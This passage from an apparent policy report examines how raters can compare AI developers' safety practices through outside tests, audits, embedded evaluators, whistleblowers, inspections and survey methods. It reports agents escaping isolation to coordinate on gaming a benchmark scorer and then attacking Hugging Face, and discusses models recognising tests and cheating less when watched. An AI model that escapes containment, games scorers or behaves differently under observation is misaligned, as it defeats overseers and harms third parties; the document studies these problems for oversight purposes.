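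Outside tests can still improve a rater's estimate of whether a company that publishes nothing runs a certain safety test. In the earlier example, half of companies run the test but only a tenth of those publish it, so a silent company has a 47% chance of running it. Suppose that an outsider then checks the models, and that 80% of companies that run the test have a model that passes the outsider's check, compared with 30% of those that don't. Of 95 silent companies, 51 would have a model that passes, and 36 of those (71%) would run the test. Of the 44 with a model that fails, only 9 (20%) would. With these invented percentages, a rater who assumed that every silent company with a passing model runs the test would be wrong about more than a quarter of them.

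A bad result from an outsider's test of an open-weight model shows that the model itself lacks strong safeguards, but not whether the developer looked for the problem before release. The developer could have run excellent tests, seen the danger and released the model anyway, which would be good risk assessment followed by a bad decision.

Tests of released models also miss what a company does with models it hasn't released. OpenAI's results for cheating are the best in Gray Swan's table. Yet Faisal reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents got around their isolation and posted over 70,000 messages to one another on a bulletin board OpenAI had not approved. They were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity benchmark. Their escape led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may have fixed the problem before it released Astra, or Astra may differ from the models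 involved. But testing OpenAI's public models in June could not have revealed that its internal models would escape in July.

Testing a model's answers cannot reveal many other things that matter for safety, such as whether a thief could steal the weights, whether staff can raise concerns without losing their jobs, or whether executives would delay a profitable release. Timing is also a problem for open-weight models. People had been able to download GLM-5.2 for three weeks when CAISI published its findings.

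### Tests reflect what their makers worry about

Governments test models for the problems that concern them. China's official tests combine safety with censorship, so a model can score well by refusing to discuss events that a Western tester would expect it to describe accurately.

American tests also reflect national priorities. Half of CAISI's results on GLM-5.2 concern the model's capabilities, with charts comparing the strongest American and Chinese models over time. The assessment also records Z.ai's revenue and stock-market value. These facts help officials judge how far a competitor trails the United States, but they have little to do with whether the competitor is careful about safety.

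Concordia AI, CAISI and Gray Swan all test for help with biological weapons, and CAICT and CAISI both test for misuse in cyberattacks. A rater could base international comparisons on shared subjects like these and report the rest separately. Even then, setting the pass mark requires judgement, because many questions about viruses or software flaws have honest uses. A tester who wants models to refuse more of these questions will grade a permissive developer more harshly.

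### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in real use. Testers can easily leave clues by accident, such as an invented company with only three employees, a password left in an obvious place, or a computer with no internet connection. The model may then take more care because it has learned that graders penalise bad behaviour, or less care if it concludes that no real person can be harmed.

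The first kind of error can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model recognises 90% of tests, and cheats in 2% of the runs it recognises as tests and 20% of all other runs. Testers would find it cheating in 3.8% of runs. A second model that never recognises a test and cheats in 10% of all runs would look much worse, although it cheats half as often in real use. If more capable models are better at spotting tests, this error will tend to make the companies that build them look better than they should.

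Keeping test questions private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still recognise an unfamiliar question as the sort of thing a tester would ask. Arena's use of real conversations should help, because its requests came from people who weren't writing a test. Its sandbox may still have revealed the test, since an agent that tries to send a fraudulent email and finds no network has some reason to suspect that the task isn't real.

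If the developer lets testers see a model's written reasoning, they can look there for signs that the model recognises it is being tested. They can also make small changes to a scenario and check whether the model's behaviour changes. A more direct check would compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. For a closed model, outsiders would need access to the records of ordinary use, which belong to the developer and its customers.

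## Evidence from inside companies

Someone working inside a company can see things that tests of its released models miss, such as how its agents behave in ordinary use or which results never reached a system card. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company monitors all internal uses of it.

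Auditors, embedded evaluators, questionnaires, whistleblowers and official inspectors can all provide some of this information. These sources differ in how much they cover and in who decides what the public learns.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would look at misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An audit would cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm before release and because the risk depends partly on how the company makes decisions.

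The more confidence auditors want to offer, the more access they need. That could include the model's internal workings, records of training and computing use, governance documents and interviews with staff. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Mainly one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
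| **AAL-2** | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| **AAL-3** | The company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | All of this, while ruling out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer runs ten dangerous-capability evaluations and gives the auditor the results of eight. An AAL-1 auditor could confirm that the eight results are accurate. An AAL-2 auditor who interviews staff and reads governance records might learn about the other two. Only an AAL-4 auditor could confidently rule out important omissions. A rater who gives credit for an audit therefore needs to know the audit's level as well as its conclusion.

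Auditors also need to be independent, so the paper proposes requiring them to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit jobs and the industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. A nonprofit similar to the board that oversees American accounting firms would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

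Even with an independent audit, the public might see only a summary or a redacted version of the report, while the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators received it in full. A rater would still depend on a document, but the auditor would have written it.

Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already assess AI companies and would probably get more work if audits became routine. But the conditions they propose would also constrain those organisations, and some of the current arrangements don't yet meet those conditions.

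### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has access to a company similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting a team of embedded evaluators and urged its competitors to do the same. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would host one too.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some details would help malicious actors and others are commercially sensitive. Evaluators could see that information and publish their conclusions.

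A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and delay publication.

| Evaluator and host | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risk assessments by six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models try to subvert the company's controls; six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and evidence from staff conversations needs its confirmation or independent proof |
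| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably its monitoring | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating; six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

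OpenAI's agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

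OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment but welcomes it, because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything. Anthropic doesn't offer every evaluator METR's terms either, and the others get less access and more limited rights to publish.

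Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model at OpenAI, but it can publish results only for released models. This restriction could matter a great deal. If Transluce found a serious problem in the internal model, it could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report, but not the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also experimental.

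Some of the other terms let readers learn more than usual from what OpenAI withholds. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo Research learned from staff, Apollo Research can publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI also can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined. Readers still won't know what is behind a refusal, but they will know that OpenAI had something it chose not to confirm, which an ordinary system card doesn't reveal.

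### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are also no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

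Accenture therefore has two financial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. A rater should give its findings less weight than the same findings from an evaluator with no such ties, although the ties don't prove that Accenture will be lenient.

Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion but was turned down.

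Social as well as financial ties can compromise an evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw altogether if its staff had to be as independent as financial auditors.

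Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, but Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it can still work independently, but a finding that threatens an important release would be a harder test.

### What the evaluators have found

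Most of the published findings come from METR's work with Anthropic, because OpenAI's embedded assessments had barely begun by early December 2026. These findings are about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which matters because very fast progress could leave too little time to make new models safe.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May, using non-public material. It judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the catastrophic risk from models automating research, and it expected the company to revise the public version.

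The next risk report, in August, allows a rare direct comparison between what a company told the public and what it told an evaluator. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

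Anthropic's public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader might reasonably have imagined a figure such as 1.3 or 1.5. A rater checking only for accuracy would have found nothing wrong with the statement.

The difference also affected how close Anthropic appeared to be to its own limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

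METR could publish these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is legitimate, and it also makes leaders in Ding's model reluctant to publish warnings. METR listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss, but readers can't check how well the redacted evidence supports its conclusions.

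The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Evaluators with little access see little that a company needs to redact, so measuring openness by counting redactions would rank this review above the later assessment, in which METR saw far more.

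For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, so that METR could assess the risk of agents misbehaving inside the companies. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. A joint assessment like this makes the companies easier to compare because each faces the same questions over the same period.

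### Asking companies

A questionnaire is much cheaper than an embedded team and can reach many more companies. The Future of Life Institute designed its 2026 survey to fill gaps in the public record. It has 16 questions on whistleblowing, nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams, six on outside testing before release, and three on the internal use of models. An ordinary system card would cover few of these subjects.

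Companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey can add useful detail, though the institute can't verify them. OpenAI, for example, said that outside testers of o3 had received the final release candidates as well as early versions. That matters because a test of an early version may not apply to the model that customers get.

A list of testers doesn't show how independent they were. Transluce's published terms cover most of what a good questionnaire should: who paid, who chose the staff, what the staff could see, and who could change the report. If every developer gave these details for every tester, a rater could tell a paid contractor whose client controls publication from an unpaid evaluator with editorial control.

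SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply to survey responses that the institute publishes. If so, large developers' answers may be more trustworthy than those of companies the law doesn't cover.

A company that doesn't answer the survey loses marks, as xAI did in 2026, and raters lose information where other sources are weakest. The survey mostly added information about companies that were already the best documented, since four of the five that answered that year had also given METR access to their internal models. For Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, raters had neither survey answers about internal use nor comparable evidence from METR.

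### Asking staff

Staff can say whether a policy works in practice, which is usually not clear from a company's official answer. The construction study by Probst and colleagues showed the value of asking them, because contractors whose staff reported a poor safety climate also hid the largest share of their injuries. The EU's code of practice lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, anonymous surveys that find staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.

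A rater comparing countries would do better to ask about events than about attitudes. Air traffic staff in different countries gave systematically different answers about safety culture, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety. Answers to "In the past year, did your team release a model before finishing its planned safety tests?" are less likely to vary for such reasons than answers to "Does your company take safety seriously?"

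Staff may still be afraid to answer. Randomised response, a survey method that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, offers some protection. In one version, each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" does not reveal that person's true answer. If 60% of staff answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the heads. The other 10 points come from the half who told the truth, so the true rate is about 20%.

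The protection makes the result less precise. With 400 respondents, the margin of error on that 20% would be about 10 percentage points, so the method would suit large companies better than small ones. It also doesn't prevent a biased sample. If the company chooses the sample, it can leave out the safety team, and if a rater contacts staff directly, the angriest may be the most likely to reply.

### Whistleblowers

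A whistleblower can reveal what a company has kept from auditors and evaluators. But whistleblowers come forward only occasionally, and the law affects whom they can safely tell.

US federal whistleblower laws cover particular subjects, such as securities fraud, and are poorly suited to AI safety. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can warn certain managers, federal authorities or the state attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

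SB 53 makes published promises useful to whistleblowers, so a vague safety framework gives staff less to report. If a large developer skips a test it promised in its framework, it may have broken the law, and an employee on the safety team can report the breach. If the framework never mentioned the test, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, which is much harder to judge.

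The EU's protection covers more people. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and an employer who punishes someone after a report has to show that it acted for another reason. People who go to the press get protection only in limited circumstances, such as when officials have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. The directive may also offer little help to staff in California or Beijing, even if their company sells its models in Europe.

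China has no comparable general law. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to reward and strictly protect insiders who report serious violations, but this guidance gives employees no right they can easily enforce. An employee who described internal tests to a foreign rater could also be accused of revealing trade or even state secrets. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai. The lack of public complaints from Chinese AI staff is therefore very weak evidence that they have no cause for complaint.

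All three systems steer reports towards companies or officials, so most of what whistleblowers reveal may never reach a rater. California partly addresses this by requiring its attorney general, from 2027, to publish an annual summary of reports from protected staff without identifying them. The summary could show whether problems are common in the industry, but not which company is responsible.

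### Official inspection

Inspectors don't need a company's invitation, and their powers differ even more than whistleblower protection does.

| | Protection for staff who speak up | Officials' powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | California protects staff who work on severe risks; federal protection depends on the subject | No general federal power to inspect safety work; state prosecutors can issue subpoenas |
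| **European Union** | Covers employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself |
| **China** | Guidance promises rewards and protection, but there is no general law | Regulators can inspect AI services, and police can enter premises |

The EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the office can't tell from a company's documents whether the company complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine. These powers mostly cover documents and models, so the office may learn less than an embedded evaluator could from talking to staff.

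Chinese officials can probably see more inside AI companies than officials elsewhere can. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, providers must cooperate with inspections and explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work. Police rules from 2018 also allow officers to enter internet companies' premises, question managers and copy records. But if inspectors check only for banned content, they learn little about whether a developer tested its model's ability to help people make biological weapons.

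American officials mostly investigate after something has gone wrong, as California's attorney general did with OpenAI, and a company might not answer a subpoena fully. SB 53 doesn't require regular audits, which might find problems earlier.

### Who lets evaluators in

Inside access makes raters less dependent on what companies publish, but it doesn't remove bias in comparisons between companies. Access is mostly voluntary, and the best-documented examples are American. The four companies in METR's joint exercise also had the four highest scores in the 2026 AI Safety Index.

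If the Future of Life Institute added a seventh domain for inside access and gave those four companies an A (4.0) and the others an F (0), Meta's lead over Z.ai would grow from 0.44 points to 0.95, although neither company had changed how it tests its models. This rating would treat the lack of an embedded evaluator much as existing ratings treat the lack of a system card.

A company's refusal to give an outside evaluator access can be a sign that it has something to hide, but some companies may lack an evaluator for other reasons. A Chinese developer would have trouble giving an American nonprofit the access that METR has at Anthropic. Chinese officials might object to foreigners reading internal records, and the developer might fear that the findings would reach the US government, which already accuses the Chinese AI industry of military ties. A smaller company may never have received an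 offer. A rater should at least ask whether a suitable evaluator was available before deducting points.

Access and control over publication also need separate scores. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model only through its programming interface, so it saw much less than METR saw at Anthropic. But DeepSeek had no veto over the findings, while Anthropic could have blocked the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. If raters scored only the depth of access, DeepSeek would get no credit for giving up control of the results.

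Governments could legally require companies to give evaluators access. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most risk management is still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. The EU's powers already cover Chinese developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe. If a regulator also chose the evaluators, companies could no longer pick a friendly one or cancel the arrangement after a bad report.

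Inspectors could visit a random sample of developers rather than all of them. If they chose one in five each year, a company that skipped a promised test would have about a 49% chance of a visit within three years. The results would also represent the whole group, whereas companies that volunteer for scrutiny are probably more careful than average.

A duty would work only as well as the inspectors who enforce it. They may lack the expertise to judge a biological-weapons evaluation, or look mainly for the problems that worry their government. A government that wants its own AI companies to win also has a reason to be lenient with them. And if the regulator keeps the findings private, a rater will still know less about the company than the officials do, unless the law requires the officials to publish at least which risks they examined and whether they found a serious problem.

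## Comparing developers across jurisdictions

Inspectors and embedded evaluators reach only a few developers, most of them American. A rater who wants to cover the rest has to compare a company that publishes its tests with one that files them with a regulator, and perhaps one that has told nobody about them. Several methods would make that comparison fairer than a single letter grade does, though each has drawbacks.

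### When equal scores mean different things

A measure has measurement equivalence if the same score means the same thing in different groups or countries. If a safety rating has it, two equally careful developers get the same score wherever they work, apart from random error.

Self-reported health can't be reliably compared across places. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that Kerala has India's highest literacy and longevity but also, by a wide margin, its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where medical services are poor and lives are short, has one of the lowest rates. Americans report even more illness than Keralans. Ranking the three places by these answers would put Bihar first for health.

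Researchers usually test for equivalence by modelling each indicator separately:

score = τ + λ × practice + error

Here τ is the score of a company that does nothing, and λ is how many points a company gains for each extra unit of practice. Researchers check that the same indicators rise and fall together in each country, then that λ is the same, then that τ is the same. They can compare the countries' averages only if all three checks pass. Suppose λ is 1 in two countries, but τ is 2 in the country where companies routinely publish policies and 0 in the other. A company with 5 units of practice would score 7 in the first country and 5 in the second, and the gap would reflect only the difference in publishing habits.

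Such models normally need hundreds of cases, and the 2026 AI Safety Index covers only three Chinese companies. Even with more companies, the checks would mainly reveal indicators that are out of line with the rest. If Chinese companies publish less about everything, all their document-based scores will be too low, so none will stand out, and a researcher could mistake the gap for weaker practice. King and colleagues make a similar objection to judging one survey question against the average of the others, because this assumes the others are unbiased.

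A rater therefore needs evidence from outside the rating. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, gives the examples of using public records to check whether people who say they voted did so, and medical tests to check how people rate their own health. Outsiders' tests of open-weight models can provide a similar check on ratings of AI developers. If two groups of models resist misuse equally well in the same tests, but one group's developers get lower grades for safeguards, the grades probably don't mean the same thing for both groups.

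### Scoring practice, disclosure and verification apart

A rater could publish three results for each indicator: what the company does, what it discloses and to whom, and how strongly anyone else has confirmed it. Here is how that might look for dangerous-capability testing in 2025.

| | Practice | Disclosure | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Outside groups tested o3 before release | Findings in the system card | Named testers, but OpenAI had the final say over the card |
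| **xAI** | Commissioned no independent tests of Grok 3 before release | Admitted this in a survey | xAI's own word |
| **DeepSeek** | May have tested for hacking and self-copying | None | One anonymous source |

xAI and DeepSeek both got zero for risk assessment, which hid the difference between them. Separate scores for disclosure and practice would also suit different users. An insurer mostly needs to know about practice, while a campaigner for transparency may care more about disclosure. Averaging the two scores would hide how they differ, because a company with 90 for disclosure and 30 for practice would tie with one that scored 60 on both.

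Three results are harder to fit in a headline than one, and journalists might average them anyway. Many entries in the practice column would also be guesses.

A verification score could bring back the national bias the rater was trying to remove. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that Chinese law requires companies to store "important data" in China and get approval before sending it abroad, while American export controls and investment reviews can block access in the other direction. The founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside assessors, are all in the United States or Britain. If a rater trusts only evaluators like these, Chinese companies will get low marks for verification regardless of what they do. The rater could instead accept a domestic auditor whose methods and independence it can examine, and grade how much assurance the audit provides.

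### Leaving unknowns unknown

Suppose a rater checks two firms against ten indicators but can't find information on some of the indicators. The rater can report the lowest and highest scores that the evidence allows for each firm, instead of scoring those indicators as zero.

| | Met | Unmet | Unknown | Score with unknowns as zero | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A** | 4 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 40% to 90% |
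| **Firm B** | 6 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 60% to 70% |
| **Firm A, if an inspector confirms four unknowns as met** | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% to 90% |
| **Firm A, if the inspector finds those four unmet** | 4 | 5 | 1 | 40% | 40% to 50% |

The ranges overlap, so the evidence doesn't support a ranking yet, even though scoring unknowns as zero puts B 20 points ahead. An inspection could put either firm ahead or leave the ranking unresolved. If A met two of the four indicators and failed the other two, both firms would have a range of 60% to 70%.

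A rater can add a best guess within each range. If A works where few companies publish and B where most do, the chances from the earlier example of silent companies (47% for each of A's unknowns and 9% for each of B's) would give scores of about 64% for A and 61% for B. But those chances are assumptions, and a reader should be able to see how much of the score depends on them. V-Dem's *Methodology* describes a precedent. The project, based at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries on democracy and publishes a best estimate of each value with a range around it.

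For AI, the ranges may be too wide to be much use. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries on 30 AI agents. If each entry were a pass-or-fail indicator of equal weight, the average range would be at least 56 points wide. For agents from Moonshot and Manus, which had information on only one of eight safety topics, it would be at least 87.5 points. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

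A company can also make its range look better by hiding its failures. If Firm B had not disclosed its three unmet indicators, its range would be 60% to 100% instead of 60% to 70%. Readers should therefore use the low end when they need assurance. For example, a hospital choosing a model could reasonably require a developer to demonstrate at least 60% of the practices, which B does and A doesn't. Claims about what A actually does should use the full range. A rater could also record whether a company has refused a suitable confidential audit, since a company with good results would have less reason to refuse one.

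### Accepting other kinds of proof

Some unknowns would disappear if raters accepted evidence other than public documents. A filing with a regulator or a state test can be the functional equivalent of a published report. The EU already allows something similar. *AI Act Documents* reproduces the rule that developers of systemic-risk models who follow neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". These developers have the same duties as the others but prove compliance differently.

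Whether an equivalent deserves credit depends on the risk and on the purpose of publication.

| Usual evidence | Possible equivalent | Does it do the same work? |
|---|---|---|
| **Published tests for harmful content** | A filing with China's internet regulator | Largely, though the tests also cover banned political content |
| **Published tests for biological weapons** | The same filing | No, because the required tests mostly cover other risks |
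| **Published software flaws** | A report to China's industry ministry | Partly, because officials learn of the flaw but users don't |
| **Published safety report on a model** | A confidential report to the EU's AI Office | For official oversight, yes, if the office confirms that it has the report |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) supports the distinction between the first two rows. It describes China's current measures as aimed mainly at content and security problems, not catastrophic risks.

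A rater who compares companies by the software flaws they disclose can penalise some for obeying the law. Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers can't publish the details before a fix is available, or share them with any overseas organisation except the vendor. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that Chinese firms disclose fewer flaws, and that VulDB, a vulnerability database acting for researchers, issued 44% of the public identifiers for flaws in their products. A rater who counted only the flaws that firms announced themselves would miss the ones VulDB identified.

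A rule's existence doesn't prove that a company followed it. Before giving credit, a rater needs evidence that the company completed the test for the model in question, that the test covered the relevant risk, and that somebody could act on a bad result. A filing number alone provides little of this evidence, but a regulator could supply most of it without revealing sensitive findings by publishing the model's name and version, the test date, the risks tested and whether the model passed.

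Outsiders can sometimes check how much a regulator's approval is worth. They could download open-weight models that passed China's content tests and ask them similar questions. If many of the models did badly, raters should give the approval less credit, although they would have to allow for filters that the companies' own services may have and the downloaded models lack.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that pressure to publish can discourage developers from looking for problems, so accepting confidential evidence may also lead to better testing. But companies could answer every question with "we comply with local law", so a company that claims credit should have to prove it deserves it.

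### Comparing companies under the same rules

A rater can avoid judging whether two countries' rules are equivalent by comparing each company only with others in its own country. In the 2026 AI Safety Index, the three Chinese companies averaged 0.74 and the five American-owned ones averaged 1.78. Z.ai scored 0.88, which is 0.14 above its group's average. Meta scored higher, at 1.32, but that is 0.46 below its group's average, so it looks worse than Z.ai when each is compared with companies that face similar laws and expectations.

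Comparing developers within one country can help a national regulator decide whom to inspect first, or help employees see whether their company lags behind others there. It also removes much of the effect of national publishing habits without requiring an estimate of that effect.

Comparing developers only with others in their own jurisdiction hides real differences between countries. If no developer in a country tests for biological risks, each gets an average mark for that testing, and the best developer in a careless group gets a good mark. Companies could use this as an excuse. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* discusses developers pointing to competitors with weaker internal governance to justify leaving their own practices unchanged. The groups can also be too small. Mistral is the only European-owned company in the index, so its group would contain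 no other company to compare it with. Large developers also often answer to several governments, since the EU's rules cover foreign companies that sell models in Europe.

Grouping companies by a shared promise avoids some of these problems. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues report that eight had failed to do so, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.ai). If eight of the 20 companies were picked at random, all three Chinese ones would be among them about 5% of the time. This is some evidence of a national difference in publication, although five of the other 17 companies had also broken the promise. The missing frameworks don't show whether the three companies did the work a framework would describe.

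### Rating the same fictional companies

People in different countries may also use a rating scale differently. King and colleagues designed anchoring vignettes to correct for this. In 2002 they asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then used the same scale to rate five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. These included Alison, who supports an opposition candidate who is about to win on the issue, and Moses, who can't vote and "suffers in silence".

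The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did, even though Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party and China had held no comparable election. King and colleagues then compared each person's answer with that person's own ratings of the fictional people, and the result reversed. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own influence below that of Moses, one of the fictional people.

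The same method could help a rater compare what staff at different AI developers say about their employers. Suppose two employees give these marks out of 5 for how careful each company is:

| | Employee X | Employee Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Fictional company that runs no dangerous-capability tests** | 2 | 1 |
| **Fictional company that tests, but releases models before the results arrive** | 4 | 2 |
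| **Fictional company that waits for the results and an outside check** | 5 | 4 |
| **Their own employer** | 4 | 3 |

X gives their employer a higher mark than Y gives theirs, but X considers their employer no better than a company that releases models before the test results arrive. Y considers their own employer more careful than such a company. After the correction, Y's employer ranks higher.

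The correction works only if people judge their own employer by the standard they apply to the fictional companies. Staff who fear their employer may flatter it and rate the fictional ones honestly, and vignettes can't fix that. Respondents also have to understand the descriptions the same way. An American might take "The company passed its safety tests" to mean tests related to biological weapons, while a Chinese reader might think of content tests, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. A description of exactly what the company tested, and when, would reduce the confusion. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* offers methods for choosing vignettes that work well.

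Vignettes can also reveal differences between expert raters. V-Dem began using them in 2015 and 2016, with 116 vignettes for 599 experts from 94 countries. Most of its experts rate a single country, so a harsh expert could make that country look less democratic than it is. V-Dem also asks some experts to rate a second country, but found that even several hundred such overlaps didn't fully solve the problem.

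The AI Safety Index's ranking could be skewed if experts judge the same evidence differently when the company is Chinese. A uniformly harsh expert is less of a problem. If the same experts grade every company in a domain, that harshness lowers all the scores and barely affects the ranking. The Future of Life Institute could test for bias by country by giving a larger panel identical evidence about a fictional company and telling half the panel that it is in Beijing and the other half that it is in San Francisco.

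Vignettes could also measure how much experts mark a company down for not disclosing something. V-Dem's vignettes contain all the information an expert needs to answer the question (V-Dem 2018), but an organization that rates AI companies could write one that doesn't say whether a fictional company tests for biological risks. It could then compare that version's grades with those for two others, one saying that the company runs the tests and one saying that it doesn't. If the version that omits the information scored the same as the one with no tests, the experts would be treating nondisclosure as a failure to test.

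Vignettes take little effort to use, but they correct only for differences in how people use a rating scale. They can't show whether a real company that publishes nothing runs the test. Staff surveys would also need strong protection for respondents. V-Dem keeps its experts' identities secret, partly because taking part could be dangerous in repressive countries, but publishes their individual ratings. The Future of Life Institute names its experts but doesn't publish their individual grades.

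### Does adjusting for culture excuse weak practice?

A rater might adjust for these differences by raising the scores of companies from countries where little safety work is public. The main objection is that a country's customs don't make a dangerous model any safer. If a developer skipped the biological tests because its domestic competitors skip them, a higher score would mislead everyone the model might harm.

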